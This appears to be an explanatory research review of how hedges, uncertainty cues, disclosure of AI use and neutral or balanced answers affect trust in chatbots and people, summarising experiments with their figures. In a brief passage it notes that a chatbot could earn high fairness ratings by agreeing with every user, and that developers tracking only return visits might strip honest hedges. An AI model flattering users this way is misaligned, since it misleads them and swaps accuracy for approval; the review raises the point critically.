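AI labels can matter a great deal when people learn something new from them. In *The Transparency Dilemma*, Schilke and Reimann (2025) studied what happens when people admit to using AI in their work. According to the University of Arizona's *Disclosing AI use can backfire, research shows*, students' trust in a professor fell by 16 percent when they learned that the professor had used AI for grading, investors' trust in firms fell by 18 percent when adverts disclosed AI use, and clients' trust in graphic designers fell by 20 percent. Trust fell even among people who knew AI well and used it often.

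These results are compatible with the ineffective label in Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's experiment. People who open a chat window expect an AI, whereas students expect their professor to read their essays and may feel cheated when they learn that an AI did the grading. The person who disclosed the AI use loses trust, but that doesn't necessarily mean students think AI grades are wrong.

The University of Arizona's *Being honest about using AI at work makes people trust you less* reports that people who don't disclose their AI use lose even more trust if they are found out later. Similarly, Eisend and colleagues found that disclosing sponsorship after the content reduced credibility more than disclosing it during the content.

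A developer that explains its rules for sensitive topics could face a similar penalty for honesty, especially if users had assumed it had none. But many users may already expect a company to have such rules, whereas students don't expect a professor to use AI.

### Suspicion that starts with the answer

In all of these experiments, someone else told participants something about the source. None tested suspicion that arises from reading a hedge, and that suspicion might work differently.

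People who only suspect steering would probably discount an answer less than people who have seen proof of it. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's participants read the chatbot's instructions, so they didn't have to guess why it answered as it did. A student who wonders why the chatbot wrote "economists disagree" has only a hunch, and there is a good innocent explanation. We would expect the student to discount the sentence less than someone who had seen a company rule requiring it.

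A hedge also gives a suspicious reader less to argue with. The participants who argued back were responding to a definite claim about rent control or a campaign's policy. Someone who suspects a chatbot is hiding something behind a hedge could press it for a straight answer or look elsewhere. They could also guess the hidden answer and believe their guess, which would change their mind more than ignoring the hedge would.

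To test this, an experimenter could show all participants the same estimate of job losses, preceded by either a hedge that fits the evidence or a stock hedge that seems out of place. The experimenter would not mention company rules or bias. Participants would revise their own estimates before explaining why they thought the hedge was there, since asking earlier might prompt the suspicion.

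## Do hedges cost an AI its credibility?

A hedge can make a chatbot less credible even if readers don't suspect a company rule behind it, because the chatbot may seem not to know the answer. Experiments with human advisers and with AI systems suggest that this effect is usually small. People believe a hedged claim less, as they should, but they tend to think almost as well of its source. A vague "I'm not sure" hurts credibility more than a range or a probability does.

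### Unsure advisers and uncertain advice

An adviser can lack confidence, or can confidently give advice that is itself uncertain. Celia Gaertig and Joseph Simmons separated the two in *Do People Inherently Dislike Uncertain Advice?* (2018), which reports 11 studies with 4,806 participants. Participants received advice about an uncertain event, such as the result of a sports game, then made a forecast and, in most of the studies, rated the advice. Some advisers sounded confident, while others began with "I am not sure but". The advice itself was either definite or uncertain, with uncertain advice giving a range of outcomes, a numerical probability, or a statement that one result was more likely than another.

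Participants rated advisers lower for saying they weren't sure, but not for giving uncertain advice. When they had to choose between two advisers, they more often chose the one whose advice was uncertain. However, people disliked it when a confident adviser added "probably", according to Chicago Booth's *Why Uncertain Advice Might Be Better Than Overconfidence*. In follow-up studies, Gaertig and Simmons (2023) put confidence intervals around numerical forecasts. In all but one study, participants chose the adviser's forecast over their own at least slightly more often when it came with an interval, although the difference was not always statistically significant.

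By this pattern, the calibrated hedge about the minimum wage should do a chatbot little harm, because it states a range and the odds without apology. But people already expect uncertainty about who will win a game, while a reader who thinks economists settled the minimum wage debate long ago may be less forgiving of a range.

Confidence also loses its appeal once a source turns out to be wrong. In *Calibration trumps confidence as a basis for witness credibility* (2007), Tenney, MacCoun and colleagues found that errors damaged the credibility of confident witnesses more than that of unconfident ones. In the British Psychological Society's account, participants compared two witnesses to a car accident. They found the confident witness more credible until they learned that both had been wrong about what they were doing earlier that day, and then they found the unconfident witness more credible.

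MacCoun, Spellman and Tenney later asked participants to choose between witnesses who contradicted each other. They concluded that credibility depends on calibration, the match between how sure a source is and how often it is right. People go by confidence when they know nothing else about the source.

Someone who asks a chatbot about a contested question often can't readily check the answer. A chatbot that flatly asserts that minimum wages reduce employment might sound more credible than one that hedges, and it could keep that advantage for years because evidence on the question arrives so slowly.

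### Ranges, vague words and disagreement

*The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers* (van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues, 2020) reports four online experiments and one on the BBC News website, with 5,780 participants in all. The experiments tested hedges about facts that somebody could in principle know, such as how many people are out of work, rather than hedges about forecasts. In the first, one text put UK unemployment at 1,484,000. Some participants read only that figure. Others also read a range ("minimum 1,413,000 to maximum 1,555,000") or a sentence warning that the estimate was uncertain and "could be somewhat higher or lower".

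The table gives the average effects of a range and of a verbal warning across the four online experiments, in standard deviations.

| Hedge | How uncertain the number seemed | Trust in the number | Trust in the source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Range | +0.43 | −0.15 | −0.03 |
| Verbal warning | +0.88 | −0.55 | −0.21 |

The range barely changed trust in the source. The verbal warning lowered trust in the number nearly four times as much as the range did, and it also slightly lowered trust in the source.

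Readers may have imagined more uncertainty than there was, because the range ran only about 5 percent either side of the estimate, while the warning gave no size. In the second experiment, wording ranging from "slightly higher or lower" to "a lot higher or lower" made no significant difference to how uncertain the number seemed.

The fourth experiment used a contested topic, migration from the EU to the UK. People with negative views of immigration trusted the figure and the civil servants responsible for it less than other people did, but a hedge did not widen the gap. On the BBC site, 1,531 readers of a live article each saw the unemployment rate as 3.9 percent, as "an estimated 3.9%", or with a range of 3.7 to 4.1 percent. The range made the rate seem slightly less certain but did not significantly change trust in it or in the statisticians.

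Telling people that experts disagree looks riskier. Gustafson and Rice (2020), in *A review of the effects of uncertainty in public science communication*, examined 68 experiments with 38,947 participants. They sorted the messages by the reason for the uncertainty:

- a known gap in knowledge ("more research is still needed")
- imprecise measurement, expressed as a range or a probability
- the possibility that later science will change the picture
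- disagreement among experts or between studies

Across the 48 publications reviewed, ranges and probabilities never had a negative overall effect. Seventeen publications reported negative effects of disagreement, and none reported a positive overall effect. Mentioning gaps in knowledge had mixed effects, and few researchers had tested the warning that science may change.

Gustafson and Rice counted a fall in belief as a negative effect, as well as a fall in credibility. By their coding, only about four of the 17 publications found that disagreement made the message or its source less credible. Most of the others found that readers believed the claim less or thought scientists were less certain about it. If the experts really do disagree, those readers understood the message.

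Other results suggest that the effects are small. In an experiment with 2,214 people, Gustafson and Rice (2019) compared all four reasons and found no significant effects except small negative effects of disagreement on one of the three topics, climate change. *A Meta-Analysis Synthesizing the Effects of Three Uncertainty Types in Science Communication* (Guo, Liu and Chen, 2025) pooled 43 articles. Admitting gaps in knowledge raised credibility by 0.09 standard deviations, while disagreement and imprecise measurement had no significant effect on it. Disagreement lowered attitudes towards the message's topic by 0.12, and imprecise measurement lowered them by 0.15, though the second estimate comes from only three studies.

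A student who reads a chatbot's statement that "Economists disagree about how minimum wages affect jobs" will probably become less sure of any answer, but these studies give little reason to expect the student to think much less of the chatbot. However, the studies all involved human sources, and readers may judge a machine more harshly if they expect it to have looked everything up.

### "I'm not sure, but..." from an AI system

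*I'm Not Sure, But…* (Kim, Liao and colleagues, 2024) reports an early experiment on hedges that an AI system expresses in words. Its 404 participants answered eight difficult yes-or-no medical questions and could use any resources they liked. Most also saw answers from an AI search engine, which the researchers had taken from Microsoft's Copilot in July 2023. Four of the eight answers were wrong.

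One group saw the answers without hedges. In two other groups, half of the answers, picked at random, opened with a hedge. The hedge was personal in one group ("I'm not sure, but it seems...") and impersonal in the other ("It's not clear, but it seems..."). A fourth group had no AI. The table gives the estimated averages.

| | No hedges | Personal hedges | Impersonal hedges | No AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
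| Final answer matched the AI's (%) | 80.9 | 74.8 | 77.6 | 58.4 |
| Confidence in the AI's answers (1–5) | 3.95 | 3.66 | 3.80 | – |
| Final answer correct (%) | 63.9 | 72.8 | 67.9 | 74.2 |
| Belief that the system is trustworthy (1–5) | 3.90 | 3.86 | 4.00 | – |
| Wish to use the system (1–5) | 3.25 | 2.91 | 3.36 | – |

Personal hedges lowered agreement and confidence but raised accuracy by about 9 points. Impersonal hedges showed the same pattern, but their effects were not significant.

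Kim and colleagues placed the hedges at random, so a hedged answer was no more likely to be wrong than any other. Accuracy still rose, probably because the hedges made people check the answers. In the group with personal hedges, participants said they had searched the internet themselves for 34 percent of hedged answers and 23 percent of unhedged ones. Their accuracy was about the same on both (76 and 74 percent), which suggests that seeing some hedges made them more careful in general.

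The system was wrong half the time, so extra doubt was likely to help. Participants without AI did at least as well as anyone else. Today's models are far more accurate than a 2023 search engine, and if a system is right 19 times out of 20, random hedges would mostly make people doubt correct answers.

It is unclear why the personal hedge had more effect. *"I am certain" is less credible than "It is certain"* (2024) suggests that personal wording also weakens human speakers' claims of certainty. But Kim and colleagues cite marketing research by Oba and Berger in which personal hedges were more persuasive than impersonal ones. When Kim and colleagues compared their two hedges directly, the only measure of trust or reliance that differed significantly was participants' wish to use the system.

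### Deserved doubt and a penalty for candour

A fall in trust after a hedge can be a good thing. Suppose a chatbot is right 60 percent of the time on some kind of question, and its users are 80 percent sure of its unhedged answers. If a hedge lowers their confidence to 60 percent, it now matches the chatbot's accuracy. If their confidence drops to 40 percent, they have overreacted and are penalising the chatbot for hedging. They also penalise it if they switch to a rival that is no more accurate but never hedges.

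Much of the doubt that Kim and colleagues found was deserved. Without hedges, participants ended up agreeing about 81 percent of the time with a system that was right 50 percent of the time. In an exploratory analysis, Kim and colleagues attributed the gain in accuracy with hedges to participants accepting fewer wrong answers, though participants still accepted too many.

Participants were less keen to use the version that wrote "I'm not sure", even though all the versions gave the same answers. One called it "very non-committal". Participants seem to have penalised the system for admitting uncertainty, but the difference was only a third of a point on a five-point scale, and impersonal hedges didn't have the same effect. Participants also didn't rate the hedging systems as less trustworthy. A developer that tracked only whether people came back would still have a reason to remove the personal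 hedges.

An honest system would hedge most on the answers it was most likely to get wrong, rather than at random, and people may trust it more for that. Kim and colleagues describe an experiment by Radensky and colleagues with a conversational music recommender, in which accurate signals of confidence raised trust the most and did not encourage people to rely on the recommender too much. Music is an easy case, though, because listeners can tell at once whether they like a song.

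People also differ in how they react to hedges. Witten (2025), in *AAU Research*, reports on a master's thesis at Aalborg University in which 24 participants put yes-or-no questions to a chatbot that sounded either sure or unsure. Confident answers raised trust, especially in the chatbot's competence. But some participants found uncertain answers more honest, and some lost trust when the chatbot was too assertive. The sample is too small to show how common each reaction is, but the results fit the earlier point that a hedge may lower ratings of competence and raise ratings of honesty.

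Careful answers are often complicated, and people may dislike the complexity itself. In *Users' Prompting Strategies and ChatGPT's Contextual Adaptation Shape Conversational Information-Seeking Experiences*, Xue, Oh and colleagues (2025) asked 937 US adults to look into one of six topics with ChatGPT. Three were controversial (Covid vaccines, climate change and immigration), and three were less so, such as highway repairs. ChatGPT used more complex language on the controversial topics. Participants who got more complex answers rated them lower in quality and found ChatGPT less likable and intelligent. Xue and colleagues also measured trustworthiness, but they don't list it among the ratings that fell.

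Xue and colleagues found that the same complex answers were associated with more favourable attitudes afterwards, for instance towards vaccination and immigration, even after they controlled for people's earlier views. People may therefore rate an answer lower and still shift their views towards it.

This is only indirect evidence about hedging. Xue and colleagues measured complexity with an index of function words such as "the" and "of", so an unhedged claim in dense prose could score high. They also didn't assign complexity at random. ChatGPT gave more complex answers to people who asked for things like references or step-by-step reasoning, and those people may be harder to please.

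### What users do next in real conversations

Participants in an experiment have to rate whatever they read, whereas ordinary users can ignore a hedge. Biswas and Lin (2026) studied ordinary users in *Signals, Evidence, and Context*. They analyzed 489,283 pairs of a chatbot's answer and the user's next message, taken from two collections of real conversations that run to 2025. In 368,644 of these pairs, the user was replying to a checkable claim or recommendation.

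An AI model sorted those replies into three groups. A reply counted as accepting the answer if the user carried on without questioning it, as checking it if the user asked for a source or wrote something like "Are you sure?", and as challenging it if the user disputed it or offered a correction. Users checked or challenged 28.7 percent of the answers.

Biswas and Lin then compared answers with and without particular features. A ratio of 1.10 for checking means that the number of users who check, relative to the number who accept, is 10 percent higher when the feature is present. If 10 users checked for every 70 who accepted without the feature, 11 would check for every 70 who accepted with it. The ratios account for answer length, opening topic, stage of the conversation, and model or platform.

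| Feature of the answer | Checking | Challenging |
|---|---|---|
| Uncertainty cue | 1.10 | 1.04 |
| Suggestion to verify | 1.23 | 1.24 |
| Web address | 1.73 | 1.86 |
| Refusal | 1.83 | 2.09 |

Users were only slightly more likely to question an answer after a hedge, and they leaned a little towards asking rather than objecting. In conversations about technical help, they challenged hedged answers less than unhedged ones (a ratio of 0.86). They questioned answers with partial refusals much more often, especially when they were looking for information, where the ratio for challenging was 2.93. There were only 2,159 of these refusals, all in answers that still contained something to check.

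The data don't establish that refusals double the number of objections, because hedges and refusals were not assigned at random. A model tends to hedge when a question is hard, and users have more reason to challenge answers to hard questions, whatever the wording. Biswas and Lin could adjust for the topic of a user's first message but not for the difficulty of each question or the quality of the answer. They also examined one feature at a time, so the ratio for a hedge includes the effect of anything that usually comes with it, such as a disclaimer.

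The row for web addresses shows how misleading a causal reading could be. Users checked and challenged answers with a link far more often than answers with a hedge, but few people would infer that links ruin a chatbot's credibility. Users may have asked for links because they were already doubtful, or they may have followed the links and found a mistake.

Some users are also more sceptical than others. In the most sceptical tenth of conversations with at least five relevant exchanges, users questioned about 70 percent of the answers or more. The analysis leaves out people who closed the window after a refusal, because they sent no next message, and it counts people who looked the answer up elsewhere and came back satisfied as accepting.

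Even setting these problems aside, users can question an answer without distrusting the chatbot. Perhaps a good hedge should prompt them to ask "Are you sure?" Biswas and Lin detected uncertainty by matching patterns of words, which would not distinguish a hedge that fits the evidence from a stock one. Still, their ratios are so close to 1 that hedges are unlikely to routinely provoke a backlash.

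### One doubtful claim or a doubtful answer

A chatbot can hedge one claim ("the estimate of job losses is very uncertain") or its whole answer ("some of this may be wrong"). The two kinds of hedge probably affect its credibility differently.

Suppose an answer makes four claims. Three are 95 percent likely to be true and the fourth is 50 percent likely. Readers who see only a hedge on the whole answer, and who judge its overall reliability perfectly, should give each claim the average:

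(3 × 0.95 + 0.50) ÷ 4 ≈ 0.84

If an answer makes four claims and only the fourth is weak, a general disclaimer above the answer will lead readers to trust the first three too little and the fourth far too much. A hedge on the fourth claim alone lets them give the right weight to all four and see which one to look up. It may also look less like a company rule, because it is easy to write a rule that puts the same sentence above every answer on a topic, but harder to write one that picks out the weakest estimate.

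Kim and colleagues' results suggest that hedges lower people's confidence mainly in the answers that contain them. Participants' confidence in hedged answers was 3.44 with personal hedges and 3.65 with impersonal ones. Their confidence in the same systems' unhedged answers was 3.88 and 3.95, close to the 3.95 for the system that never hedged. No group saw a hedge on every answer, so the experiment doesn't show how much that would have lowered confidence.

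*Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (Villavicencio, Pan and Wang, 2026) seems to be the closest test so far of hedges at different levels within an answer. The researchers gave 192 people eight medical questions with answers from an AI model. Half the answers were wrong. One group saw no uncertainty scores. The others saw the same text with scores for the whole answer, for each step of the reasoning, or for individual words.

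Scores for the steps are the closest to a hedge on one claim. They didn't change how often participants agreed with the AI, but they made participants check less. With these scores, participants clicked a link on 32 percent of questions and searched the web on 25 percent, compared with 56 and 34 percent with no scores. Scores for individual words raised agreement from 67 to 73 percent, perhaps because unhighlighted words looked safe. Scores for the whole answer didn't significantly change agreement or checking, though participants became a little less sure of their own final answers.

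None of the displays improved accuracy, which stayed between 62 and 66 percent. They also didn't significantly change confidence in the AI's answers or opinions of the system, so showing uncertainty did not detectably hurt the AI's credibility in this experiment.

The experiment doesn't settle whether a worded hedge works better on one claim than on the whole answer. Participants saw numbers and graphics instead of worded hedges, and the format changed with the level, from a bar for the whole answer to a diagram for the steps and red shading for the words. Villavicencio and colleagues also calculated the word scores differently from the others. Any of these differences could explain the results. A direct test would use the same words in both places and ask people how much they believed each claim.

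The drop in checking is still a reason for caution about precise hedges. Readers may take a hedge on one sentence as a sign that the model has checked the others. Villavicencio and colleagues note that models' uncertainty scores are often overconfident. If a model flags the wrong sentence, a reader could spend time checking a correct claim and accept a false one.

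## Does presenting both sides look fair or evasive?

A neutral answer tends to look fair when it sets out each side's case, and evasive when it only declines to choose between them. This is probably the best way to reconcile two sets of findings that seem to conflict. In experiments on human speakers, people who decline to take sides on a political issue can lose more trust than people who openly disagree with their listeners. In a large study of AI answers, readers on opposing sides approved of balanced answers almost as much as answers that argued for their own view.

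### People who stay out of it

*When and Why “Staying out of It” Backfires* (Silver and Shaw, 2022) reports 11 experiments with 4,383 participants. In one scenario, a reporter asks a businessman who may run for office whether American football players should have to stand for the national anthem. He replies that the issue is complex, then either says he can't take a side or gives the opinion that most of his audience rejects. Participants rated how sincere, trustworthy and honest he was on a seven-point scale. He averaged 5.39 when he contradicted his audience and 3.48 when he took no side. The gap was nearly as wide among participants who shared the audience's view (5.01 against 3.25).

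Silver and Shaw think listeners consider what a speaker stands to gain. If a new employee agreed with her colleagues about gun control, she could honestly tell them so and they would like it. So when she says she would rather not express an opinion, they suspect that she disagrees and is hiding it. Participants drew this inference, judging a speaker who used the same words to be more conservative in front of a liberal audience and more liberal in front of a conservative one.

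Grossman's apple buyers reason similarly when they take a seller's silence to mean an empty box. But disagreement alone can't explain the distrust here, because participants trusted the businessman who openly opposed his audience more, even though they thought he disagreed with it more strongly. Speakers seem to lose trust because they appear to be hiding something.

The distrust carried over into some decisions about money. In one experiment, 600 participants gave their view on gun ownership, saw how a partner had responded, and then played a game in which each player could cooperate with or betray the other. They trusted a partner who declined to take a side less than one who disagreed with them (4.20 against 5.07), but they cooperated with both about equally often (70.5 and 72.7 percent of the time). When another 402 participants had to choose between the two kinds of partner, 61 percent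 picked the one who disagreed.

Giving a reason helps, though it matters which reason. Silver and Shaw had 548 participants imagine a new acquaintance joining a group of friends who shared the participant's view on gun control. The acquaintance either disagreed with the group or preferred not to take sides.

| The acquaintance's reply | Trust (1–7) | Inferred disagreement (−3 to +3) | Seemed informed |
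|---|---|---|---|
| Disagrees openly | 5.29 | 1.52 | 4.19 |
| Takes no side, no reason given | 4.46 | 0.81 | 4.33 |
| Takes no side, avoids politics with friends | 4.80 | 0.78 | 4.10 |
| Takes no side, sees good arguments on both | 4.97 | 0.27 | 4.69 |
| Takes no side, doesn't know enough | 5.04 | 0.23 | 2.79 |

Pleading ignorance left the smallest gap in trust, one that was not statistically significant, but it made the acquaintance look much less informed. Seeing merit on both sides did almost as well for trust and made the acquaintance look better informed than anyone else.

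Chatbots use versions of all these replies. "As an AI, I don't take political positions" is a general rule, like avoiding politics with friends. "Economists disagree" is closer to saying that both sides have good arguments. "I don't have the data" is a claim of ignorance, which could damage trust in a system that people consult for its knowledge.

### When the penalty goes away

In another scenario, a businesswoman running for office tells a rally that she can't take a side on spending for border security. Some participants also learned that she later privately reminded her husband that she had always been neutral on the issue. Learning this raised trust in her from 3.04 to 5.02, which was not significantly below the 5.21 she got for openly opposing the crowd. Participants were also more willing to vote for her than for the version of her who disagreed with them. So people don't object to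 neutrality if they believe it is real.

People also trust a neutral speaker more when he has less reason to hide his views. Participants trusted a county judge who called himself neutral on gun control more when he was about to retire (3.86) than when he was about to seek re-election (3.19). Silver and Shaw didn't include a judge who openly disagreed with participants, so we can't tell from this experiment whether retirement removed the whole penalty for claiming neutrality or only part of it.

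Neither condition fits a chatbot neatly. A chatbot isn't running for office, but its developer could lose customers on both sides. It also has no private life that could confirm its neutrality, although a published rule or an outside audit might partly do so.

Inferring hidden disagreement also makes sense only if the speaker knows the listener's views. A chatbot that has no information about a student's politics has no particular reason to hide an opinion from that student. But if the student had spent several messages defending a higher minimum wage, as the users in Timoneda's audit did with their own topics, a refusal to take sides could look like tactful disagreement.

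Silver and Shaw suspect that people are more forgiving when a job calls for impartiality, as a judge's or a journalist's does. They didn't test this, and one of their own results gives some reason to doubt it. When a judge in their scenarios declined to take a side on abortion, participants still inferred that the judge disagreed with the audience.

### Hiding a view or not caring

Gabrielle Adams, Rachel Ruttan and Katherine DeCelles later ran 11 more studies that mainly measured how moral a neutral person seems, and reported them in *Indifferent or Impartial?* Kelly (2026), in *Staying neutral can hurt your reputation, study finds*, describes one of these studies, in which 600 people read about a colleague who supported, opposed or was neutral on increasing immigration. They rated the neutral colleague just as poorly as one who disagreed with them.

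In some of these studies, taking a neutral position lowered ratings of a person's honesty more than ratings of their morality. When participants read a Facebook post about affirmative action, they rated a neutral poster's honesty at 4.14 out of 7, below both a poster who disagreed with them (4.64) and one who agreed (5.11). They rated the neutral poster 4.20 on "moral" and the one who disagreed 3.97, but this difference was not significant.

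Adams and colleagues doubt that suspicion of a hidden opposing view explains their results, because the differences in moral ratings remained after they adjusted for what participants thought the person privately believed. That check is weaker than it sounds, because it seems to adjust for whether the person privately supported or opposed the policy, not whether they privately disagreed with the participant.

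Another possibility is that neutral people seem not to care. Zlatev (2019), in *I May Not Agree With You, but I Trust You*, found that people place more trust in someone who cares about a social issue, even someone on the other side, because caring suggests integrity. A study by Adams and colleagues fits this. Participants imagined a holiday dinner at which a guest gave an opinion on a nearby site for supervised drug injection, and the neutral guest struck them as more apathetic and more strategic than guests who took a side. When the researchers tested these impressions one at a time, apathy helped explain the guest's lower moral ratings and seeming strategic did not. (An analysis that tested all the impressions together gave a different result for seeming strategic.)

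Silver and Shaw argue against the apathy explanation because their participants were kinder to people who seemed truly undecided or uninformed. But a person can be undecided and still care a great deal, so both explanations may be partly right. Readers could judge a chatbot badly for either reason. One may think it is hiding a view, while another may find it cold to give a noncommittal answer to a question about people's wages.

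The kind of issue matters too. Adams and colleagues compared affirmative action with taking courses online, which few people see as a moral issue. Participants judged a neutral person to be less moral than someone who agreed with them when the issue was affirmative action, but not when it was online courses. This suggests the student would mind a neutral reply more on whether the government should raise minimum wages than on whether minimum wages reduce employment, at least if the student sees the latter as a plain question of fact.

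In one of their studies, about immigration, participants rated a colleague who opted out of the discussion as about as moral as one who agreed with them, and clearly more moral than one who claimed to be neutral. This is hard to reconcile with Silver and Shaw's finding that an acquaintance lost trust for avoiding politics among friends. Rotman Insights Hub's *The hidden risk of staying neutral* cautions that opting out may suit only some settings, such as the workplace. That could explain the difference, since people at work have an ordinary reason to keep quiet, whoever is listening.

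People tend not to expect the penalty for staying neutral. When asked what they would say about affirmative action in a conversation at work, 59 percent of participants chose neutrality, though only 23 percent were privately neutral. Most of about 100 public relations professionals would also have advised a client to stay neutral about safe injection sites. The people who write rules for chatbots may well share that instinct.

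### An answer that both sides approve of

In *Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval*, Stray, Yang and colleagues (2026) start from the idea that neutrality exists to keep the trust of people who disagree. They collected 200 questions, nearly all from Reddit, about 20 divisive US issues and generated eight answers to each question. Five came from leading models answering in their usual way, with a limit of about 150 words. GPT-5.4 wrote the other three, with instructions to argue for the policy in one, argue against it in another, and present both sides in the third. To write each balanced answer, the model shortened the two one-sided answers to paragraphs of equal length and added an opening and a closing that favoured neither side.

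Each of the 7,434 US participants gave their own position on four of the issues and rated one answer on each. One of the issues was whether to raise the federal minimum wage to $15 an hour.

Stray and colleagues define a neutral answer as the one with "maximum equal approval." Call the average approval of an answer y from the two sides s₁(y) and s₂(y). An answer is on the frontier if no other answer pleases one side more without pleasing the other side less. The neutral answer, y*, is the one on the frontier with the smallest gap between the sides:

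y* = the answer on the frontier that minimizes |s₁(y) − s₂(y)|

In theory, the gap at that point is zero, but the researchers had only eight answers to choose from, so they took the smallest gap they found. The table gives average approval across all 20 issues, on a scale where 0.5 means "neither agree nor disagree" with the statement "I approve of this AI response" and 0.75 means "agree."

| Answer | Conservative side | Liberal side |
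|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4, arguing the conservative side | 0.74 | 0.48 |
| GPT-5.4, arguing the liberal side | 0.47 | 0.75 |
| GPT-5.4, balanced | 0.68 | 0.69 |
| Claude Opus 4.6, usual answer | 0.64 | 0.70 |
| Gemini 3 Flash, usual answer | 0.62 | 0.69 |
| GPT-5.4, usual answer | 0.60 | 0.72 |
| Llama Maverick, usual answer | 0.59 | 0.70 |
| Grok 4.1, usual answer | 0.60 | 0.61 |

The definition needs a frontier so that an answer doesn't count as neutral just because it disappoints both sides equally. Grok's two scores, for example, are as close together as those of the balanced answers, but both sides liked the balanced answers more. When Stray and colleagues applied the definition to each issue separately, the balanced answers were the neutral choice on 60 percent of issues, and no other kind of answer exceeded 15 percent.

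The scores of 0.68 and 0.69 are average ratings slightly below "agree," not percentages of readers who approved. That is lukewarm, but answers that argued for the reader's own side only reached about 0.75. Balanced answers scored 0.06 points lower than those among readers on each side, a drop of under 10 percent.

Balanced answers did worse than average on some topics. When the answer included the other side, approval fell by 26 percent among conservatives on abortion and by 14 percent among liberals on moving police funds to social services. The balanced answers gave both sides the same space, so Stray and colleagues think these readers disapproved of including the other side at all.

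A high fairness rating is poor evidence that an answer is balanced. People rated answers that argued only for their own side at least as fair as answers that gave both sides, though the difference in agreement that an answer was fair was 2 percent or less. A developer who aimed only for high ratings from each user could therefore get them by agreeing with everybody.

Adams et al. found something similar with human speakers. In a study of 1,500 people, participants rated a colleague who agreed with them as more moral than a neutral one (5.29 against 4.50), even when they had learned that the agreeable colleague wanted to impress the boss and had learned of no such motive in the neutral one. Mirroring may therefore work even on users who suspect the motive behind it.

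### Complaints about balance

Only 4 percent of the ratings of balanced answers were very low, compared with 7 percent for the models' usual answers and 14 percent for one-sided ones. Participants also wrote down what they liked and disliked, and an AI model sorted the comments that came with the very low ratings.

| Complaint, as a share of very low ratings | Usual (%) | One-sided (%) | Balanced (%) |
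|---|---|---|---|
| Generic or canned | 15 | 12 | 18 |
| False balance | 6 | 7 | 10 |
| Confusing or vague | 10 | 6 | 20 |
| Failed to answer the question | 15 | 10 | 18 |

These complaints are rare overall. If 18 percent of 4 percent of readers called a balanced answer canned, that is about 7 in 1,000 readers, compared with about 4 in 1,000 who complained of false balance. The real rates are probably higher, since readers who found an answer bland but acceptable wouldn't have given it a very low score. Still, there is no sign that a large group of readers feels cheated by balanced answers.

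Someone who complains of false balance may also just be sure of their own side. One participant in the study by Stray and colleagues wrote of school vouchers that "there are not two sides of this coin." Of the very low ratings of balanced answers, 45 percent came with a complaint that the answer was one-sided, which has more to do with how partisans read than with how the answers were written. The researchers chose questions about values, where opinion is divided, so their results don't show how readers would react if a chatbot gave equal space to a view that the evidence has almost entirely ruled out.

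Some readers also wanted a clear position. Among people who liked an answer, 26 percent praised a one-sided answer for taking a reasoned stance, while 9 percent praised a balanced one for this. Readers praised balanced answers for impartiality instead, including some who noted that the answer didn't support their own view.

Other studies of balanced AI tools are smaller. Mernyk, Kamphorst and colleagues (2026) report that people found a nonpartisan, source-based AI voter guide trustworthy, and that it affected how they intended to vote. Poole-Dayan and colleagues (2026) had 1,208 participants help measure how many of the reasonable views on a question an answer represents. Their score can only go up as an answer adds perspectives. Stray and colleagues object that adding one group's view can put off another group, and that longer answers are harder to read.

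### Answering the other side's argument

Older research on persuasion suggests that how a message handles opposing arguments matters more than whether it mentions them. Daniel O'Keefe's 1999 meta-analysis compared one-sided messages with two-sided ones, which argue for a conclusion but include points against it. Two-sided messages were more persuasive if they rebutted the opposing points. Those that only mentioned the opposing points were slightly less persuasive than one-sided messages, except in advertising, where there was little difference. Martin Eisend's 2006 meta-analysis of advertising found that admitting a drawback makes the advertiser more credible, perhaps because people don't expect a seller to volunteer bad news.

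This evidence comes from human speakers and advertisers, and it concerns messages that argue for a conclusion, unlike the two balanced paragraphs about the minimum wage. It applies more directly to the factual half of the student's question. There, a chatbot could conclude that a small increase probably eliminates few jobs, then describe the studies that found larger losses and explain why their results differ. If it only added "but other studies disagree," it would be giving the weaker kind of two-sided message.

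A chatbot that won't give a verdict on raising the minimum wage can't rebut either side itself, but it could present each side's reply to the other. Supporters might answer the worry that dishwashers would lose their jobs by pointing to the many workers who would keep theirs at higher pay. Opponents might reply that a tax credit would help poor families without putting anyone out of work. Stray and colleagues' balanced answers were 150 words or fewer, which left little room for such replies. This kind of exchange might seem less canned than two separate lists of talking points, but it would take longer to read.

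### Why the findings conflict

The results of the two main sets of experiments differ most clearly on open opposition. Silver and Shaw's participants trusted an open opponent more than someone who took no side, but Stray and colleagues' participants rated balanced answers higher (nearly 0.7) than answers from the opposing side (less than 0.5).

Some of that difference comes from the questions each study asked. Silver and Shaw asked about sincerity and honesty, and a person who openly disagrees is clearly not hiding their view. Stray and colleagues mainly asked about approval, which disagreement lowers directly. But they also asked participants whether they could trust the AI and would use it again, and the overall pattern was the same, so the wording of the questions is unlikely to be the whole explanation.

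People may also expect opinions from a colleague but not from a machine. Friends talking politics want to know a newcomer's views because those views affect how they will get on. Few people need to know a chatbot's political views, and many would rather it had none. If so, a chatbot, much like the retiring judge, would have less to gain from hiding a view. This explanation is plausible but untested, because none of these experiments gave participants the same reply from a person and from an AI system. It also would not hold for readers who consider the company behind the chatbot, which does have something to gain.

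Neither team measured trust over time. Participants in Stray and colleagues' study saw one answer on each issue, to a question someone else had asked. Answers with high approval also tended to score well on trust and on willingness to use the AI again, but those are intentions after a single reading. A user who gets the same four-paragraph pattern on wages, immigration and abortion may come to see it as a formula. Silver and Shaw's participants also reacted to a single reply, so the lack of follow-up can't explain why the two studies differ. But it does limit what developers can conclude from Stray and colleagues' result.

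The most convincing difference is in what the replies contained. Silver and Shaw's speakers offered a sentence or two and no information about the issue. Stray and colleagues' balanced answers gave an argument from each side, and their study included no refusals. In Silver and Shaw's data, a speaker who mentioned good arguments on both sides, without naming any, lost much less trust than one who gave no reason. Silver and Shaw suggest that a fuller account of a moderate position might do better still. In *Let Them Down Easy!*, people strongly disliked flat refusals, which also fits this explanation, although most of the questions weren't political.

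Mediators make a similar distinction. Beyond Intractability, a newsletter about conflict, describes Ken Cloke's advice that mediators should be "omni-partial", placing themselves on both sides at once instead of staying aloof. *Pretending To Be Wise*, on the site Read the Sequences, describes the aloof kind of neutrality, in which people suspend judgement to look mature or superior. Its example is a school principal who tells two children caught fighting that it doesn't matter who started it. A stock disclaimer about a "complex and sensitive topic" sounds a little like the principal. An answer that presents each side's case in a way that side would recognize is closer to what Cloke advises.

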